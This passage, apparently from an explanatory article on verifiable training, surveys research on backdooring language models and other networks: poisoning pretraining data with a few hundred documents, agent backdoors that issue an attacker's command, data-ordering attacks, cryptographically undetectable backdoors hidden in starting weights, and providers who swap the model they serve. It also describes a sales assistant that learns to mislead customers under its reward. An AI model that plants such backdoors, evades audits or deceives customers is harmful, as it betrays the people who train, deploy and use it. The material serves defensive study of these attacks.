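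The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, although they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the training data for a 13-billion-weight model. If the client's model trained on 20 tokens per weight, a ratio the study tested at every model size, the poison would make up about one token in 380,000.

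The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in two other tests. In one, an existing model with 6.9 billion weights learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. It needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch, so Souly and colleagues suspect that success depends on how many separate updates include poisoned examples. In the other, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight model to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

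A model that writes gibberish is a nuisance rather than a danger. In its announcement, Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects. More training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later training that turns a language model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent issue a command that would run the attacker's software. The table gives the share of test requests on which the agent issued that command in at least one of 32 attempts.

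| Weights in the model | Trigger that occurs naturally on the target's machine | Rare trigger that the attacker has to plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Clean post-training therefore did not remove the backdoor, and larger models were more vulnerable. But these runs used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, so they do not show that 250 would be enough for a dangerous behaviour. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of requests. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but that is a long extrapolation from 4 billion weights.

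### Why a commitment does not make data safe

The proof shows that the trainer used the dataset with a particular hash, and it is equally valid if that dataset contains 250 poisoned documents. No participant has to cheat, because the attacker may be a stranger who posted some web pages a year before the run and has no stake to lose.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes ZkAudit, in which the trainer commits to its data, proves the training, and can later answer questions about the hidden data with further proofs, such as whether the dataset contains a certain copyrighted work. The paper reports that an audit costs as little as $10 for a small recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. It also states that ZkAudit does not protect against poisoned data. An auditor can search for a text she already knows about, but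 she doesn't know which texts are poisoned. If someone identifies them, she can use the commitment to establish which models trained on them.

Publishing the data lets anyone look for poison. At 20 tokens per weight, the client's dataset would contain about 120 billion words, which would take one person around 900 years to read without a break. In practice, programs would do the inspecting, and they have often missed well-disguised poison. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tried three detectors of unusual text on poisoned fine-tuning examples, and most configurations found none of them. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports poisoning that survived filters even when the defender knew exactly how the attack worked.

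An imperfect filter can still stop an attacker who can plant only a few documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, removing 150 of the 250 poisoned documents would have left too few for the backdoor to work, but an attacker who planted 2,500 could lose 90 per cent of them and still have enough. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines whether text planted on web pages survives crawling and filtering, and Hu and colleagues cite it as evidence that such text can reach the training data.

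Another defence is to record where each text came from. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) recommends digital signatures and source tracking, so that a developer can tell whether a file came from a trusted publisher. This would stop somebody from swapping the file on its way to the trainer, but it would not help if the publisher had unknowingly collected poisoned pages. The paper still calls poisoning in large training pipelines an open problem.

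The client can also test the finished model, and ordinary tests detect heavy contamination because it makes the whole model worse. In Halder, Dey and Pehlevan's *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026), the damage to performance on clean text grew roughly as a power of the poisoned share. A backdoor needs too little poison for these tests to detect. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, against 58.3 per cent for a clean one. Guessing the trigger is impractical if it is a random string. There are about 141 trillion strings of ten lower-case letters, and trying them all at a million a second would take four and a half years.

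Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them, for example by asking a person to confirm risky commands. This can work even if nobody knows the trigger. It is less useful against a coding assistant that inserts a subtle security flaw, since each line it writes may look reasonable. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoning can plant this behaviour.

### Clean data in a chosen order

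Even with clean data, the order of the examples affects the result. In the toy model with a single weight w, a batch averaging 3 followed by one averaging 7 takes w from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.97. In the opposite order, w goes to 0.7 and then to 0.93.

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can manipulate training by changing the order of the examples, without changing the examples themselves. The attacker controls a component that feeds data to the training program, such as the storage system. Even without access to the model being trained, the attacker can train a small model on the same batches and use it to decide what to send next.

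Their simpler attacks only degrade training. An image classifier that normally reached 90.5 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 never got above about 31 per cent when the attacker regrouped the images into different batches. When the attacker changed only the order of the batches, accuracy fell to between 78 and 80 per cent. On a news classification task, reordering the batches made almost no difference. A client who tested a damaged model would notice its low accuracy and reject it.

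The attacker can also plant a backdoor by choosing clean examples that have the same effect as poisoned ones. In the toy model, any clean batch with the same average as the poisoned batch works. With real images the match is only approximate, but a few such batches were often enough to plant the backdoor.

| Pattern used as the trigger | Attacker sees the model | Attacker does not see the model |
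|---|---|---|
| A flag-like pattern over the whole image | 91% | 68% |
| Nine white lines | 34% | 18% |

These are the best average rates at which the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer, where guessing would give 10 per cent. With doctored images, the rate was over 99 per cent. The results for the white lines suggest that the attack's success depends heavily on the trigger. The attacker also has to repeat some examples and leave out others, so a proof that every epoch used each example exactly once would rule out this form of the backdoor, but not the attacks that only change the order of the examples.

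Shumailov and colleagues worked with small networks, and nobody appears to have demonstrated a data-ordering backdoor in a large language model since. The paper's lasting contribution is its argument that developers should be able to show where a training run's randomness came from.

### Backdoors hidden in the random numbers

Random numbers also set a model's starting weights, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that tampering with these numbers can be enough to plant a backdoor. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to alter an application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it.

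The paper calls such a backdoor black-box undetectable if no efficient program that can only query the model can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if this also holds for programs that can read the weights and the training data. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The paper gives one construction that meets the weaker definition and two that meet the stronger one.

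| | Signature backdoor | Random-weight backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Undetectable to | Someone who can only question the model | Someone who can read everything |
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with a single hidden layer |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain lattice problems are hard, or, for the other network type, finding a hidden pattern in random data is hard |
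| What the company alters | The model itself | Only the random numbers |
| Can an outsider who sees a doctored input make more? | No | Yes |

The signature backdoor adds a hidden check to the model. The check treats part of each input as a message and part as a digital signature, and overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid. Nobody can find an input that triggers the backdoor without the company's key. However, someone who read the weights might notice the check, and a proof of training would exclude it because the bank's program doesn't include it.

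The random-weight backdoors are more troubling for anyone who relies on proofs, because the company runs the bank's exact program on the bank's exact data and can truthfully prove every step. In one of them, the hidden layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the layer after it. Each hidden unit computes the cosine of an angle that depends on the input. The company draws the random weights from a specially built distribution, so that adding its key to an input turns every angle by about half a circle. Each cosine then changes sign, which flips the model's decision. Telling these weights from honestly drawn ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard even for quantum computers.

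This has not been shown for large language models, which have dozens of layers and change nearly all their weights during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave open whether a backdoor in the starting weights could survive such training. They do prove that any network can be rewritten so that further training has no effect on it, but a proof of training would expose that change to the network.

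The bank's one defence that does not require finding the backdoor is to make several copies of each application, add different random noise to each, and average the model's answers. This removes the effect of a sufficiently small alteration. The bank has to know roughly how large the alteration could be, since too little noise leaves the backdoor working and too much makes decisions on honest applications less accurate.

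### Seeds that nobody could choose

A better remedy is to certify the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply them, that the trainer prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them together. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* already makes shared random numbers an input to training, so an auditor can replay the training with the same ones. But a matching replay does not rule out that someone chose the numbers to suit an attack.

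The timing of the seed also matters. If the trainer knows the seed before it commits to the data, it can arrange the data to suit the seed. Choi and colleagues' protocol lets the trainer keep trying new seeds, so if one seed in 1,000 would help an attack, the trainer would find one after about 1,000 tries. If the seed instead comes from a public random value that appears only after the trainer has committed to the data and the program, the trainer gets one try.

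In ZkAudit, the trainer publishes its commitments before public randomness determines the sequence of examples. Zhao and colleagues take their seeds from the latest block of a blockchain, so nobody can know them before the block exists. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which describes a way of checking language models' answers, points out a weakness in careless versions of the idea, which is that a time stamp on the random value does not show when the commitment became binding. Someone other than the trainer has to record that the commitment came first and refuse a second one.

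Even a hash of the data would probably be enough to prevent the random-weight backdoor. The attack needs starting weights with a very special structure, which an ordinary random-number generator would practically never produce, no matter how many seeds the trainer tried.

Public seeds do not prevent data poisoning. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents were already in random positions, so the attack does not depend on controlling the order. *zkUnlearner* (2025) identifies another gap, which arises when a company has to show that it retrained a model without a disputed example. If the dataset also contains a near-copy that produces the same gradient, the retrained model can learn the same thing from the copy, whatever order the seed produces. The paper proposes a further proof that compares the effect of each example in a batch with that of the disputed one.

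Still, an attacker who cannot exploit the randomness has weaker ways to hide a backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors whose triggers follow a secret rule that the model learns only from the labels on poisoned examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises triggers equally well. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

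Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and neither did better than chance when it was based on a hard cryptographic problem. The theorem does not cover training texts that an attacker has optimised using a secret key, or backdoors written directly into the weights. A proof of training rules out direct edits to the weights during the run, but not earlier edits to starting weights that the client took from somebody else's model.

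The defender also needs labelled examples of the trigger. She may get them from an incident or from people paid to attack the model, but until then she may not know there is a backdoor. Kaneko's result means a victim can probably work out the rule after an attack, which is some help in preventing the next one.

### Faithful execution of a harmful program

If a client wrote her own training program, a proof of correct computation shows her that the company ran it as written. But many customers would rather hire a company for its expertise and let it decide how to train the model, and a proof then shows only that the company followed its own instructions. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that verified computation solves the problem only for customers who rent hardware, and they leave the harder case to future work.

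Those instructions can contain the attack. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (2024) cites several backdoors that researchers made by changing the training process, and warns of the danger to people who download the model and use it as it is. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) modifies the training process of models that learn to write by filling in masked words, and compares the result with a simpler attack that only inserts poisoned examples. If the declared program included the modified process, a proof would still certify that the program had been run correctly.

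A program can also be harmful without containing anything hidden. Suppose a shop trains a sales assistant with a reward for every completed sale. The assistant may learn to mislead customers because that increases sales, even though every training update is computed correctly.

Reading the program is more practical than reading the data because the program is far shorter. But the program relies on libraries written by other people, and a hash of a library identifies its version without showing that it is harmless. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design lets a company keep its program private, in which case outsiders cannot read it. A reviewer can also miss a harmful line that looks like an ordinary design choice. Even if the program is public and its author is honest, reviewers still have to judge it by what its objective rewards, and a proof cannot replace that judgement.

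### The model that actually answers

A proof of training applies to one file of weights. The client has the file, so she can hash it, compare the hash with the one in the proof, and run the model herself. People who use a model over the internet see only its answers. The provider may have replaced the proved checkpoint with a smaller model to save money, or with a version it fine-tuned later. It could also run the right checkpoint but put a hidden instruction in front of every question.

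ZkAudit deals with the first two cases by requiring any later proof about the model to include a hash of the weights that matches the one from training. An answer with such a proof must come from the checkpoint in the training proof. To cover the hidden instruction, the proof would also have to show the full text the model received.

Proving every answer in full would take a lot of computation for a large model. *Seal, Then Sample* therefore proves only some of the layers, for models of up to 70 billion weights. The provider commits to the values that pass between layers, and a random challenge then determines which layers the provider must prove. Like other spot-checks, this can easily miss a single false layer, but it is much more likely to catch a replacement of the whole model, which would normally falsify nearly all the layers. TOPLOC's fingerprints take even less computation, but the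 verifier needs the model's weights.

All these checks apply to individual answers, and the provider could use its substitute model for only a few people. A random sample of answers would probably miss those cases. A fixed set of test questions would be even easier to evade, because the provider could learn to recognise the questions and send them to the right model. The provider therefore has to commit to each answer when giving it, before it can know which answers an auditor will ask it to prove.
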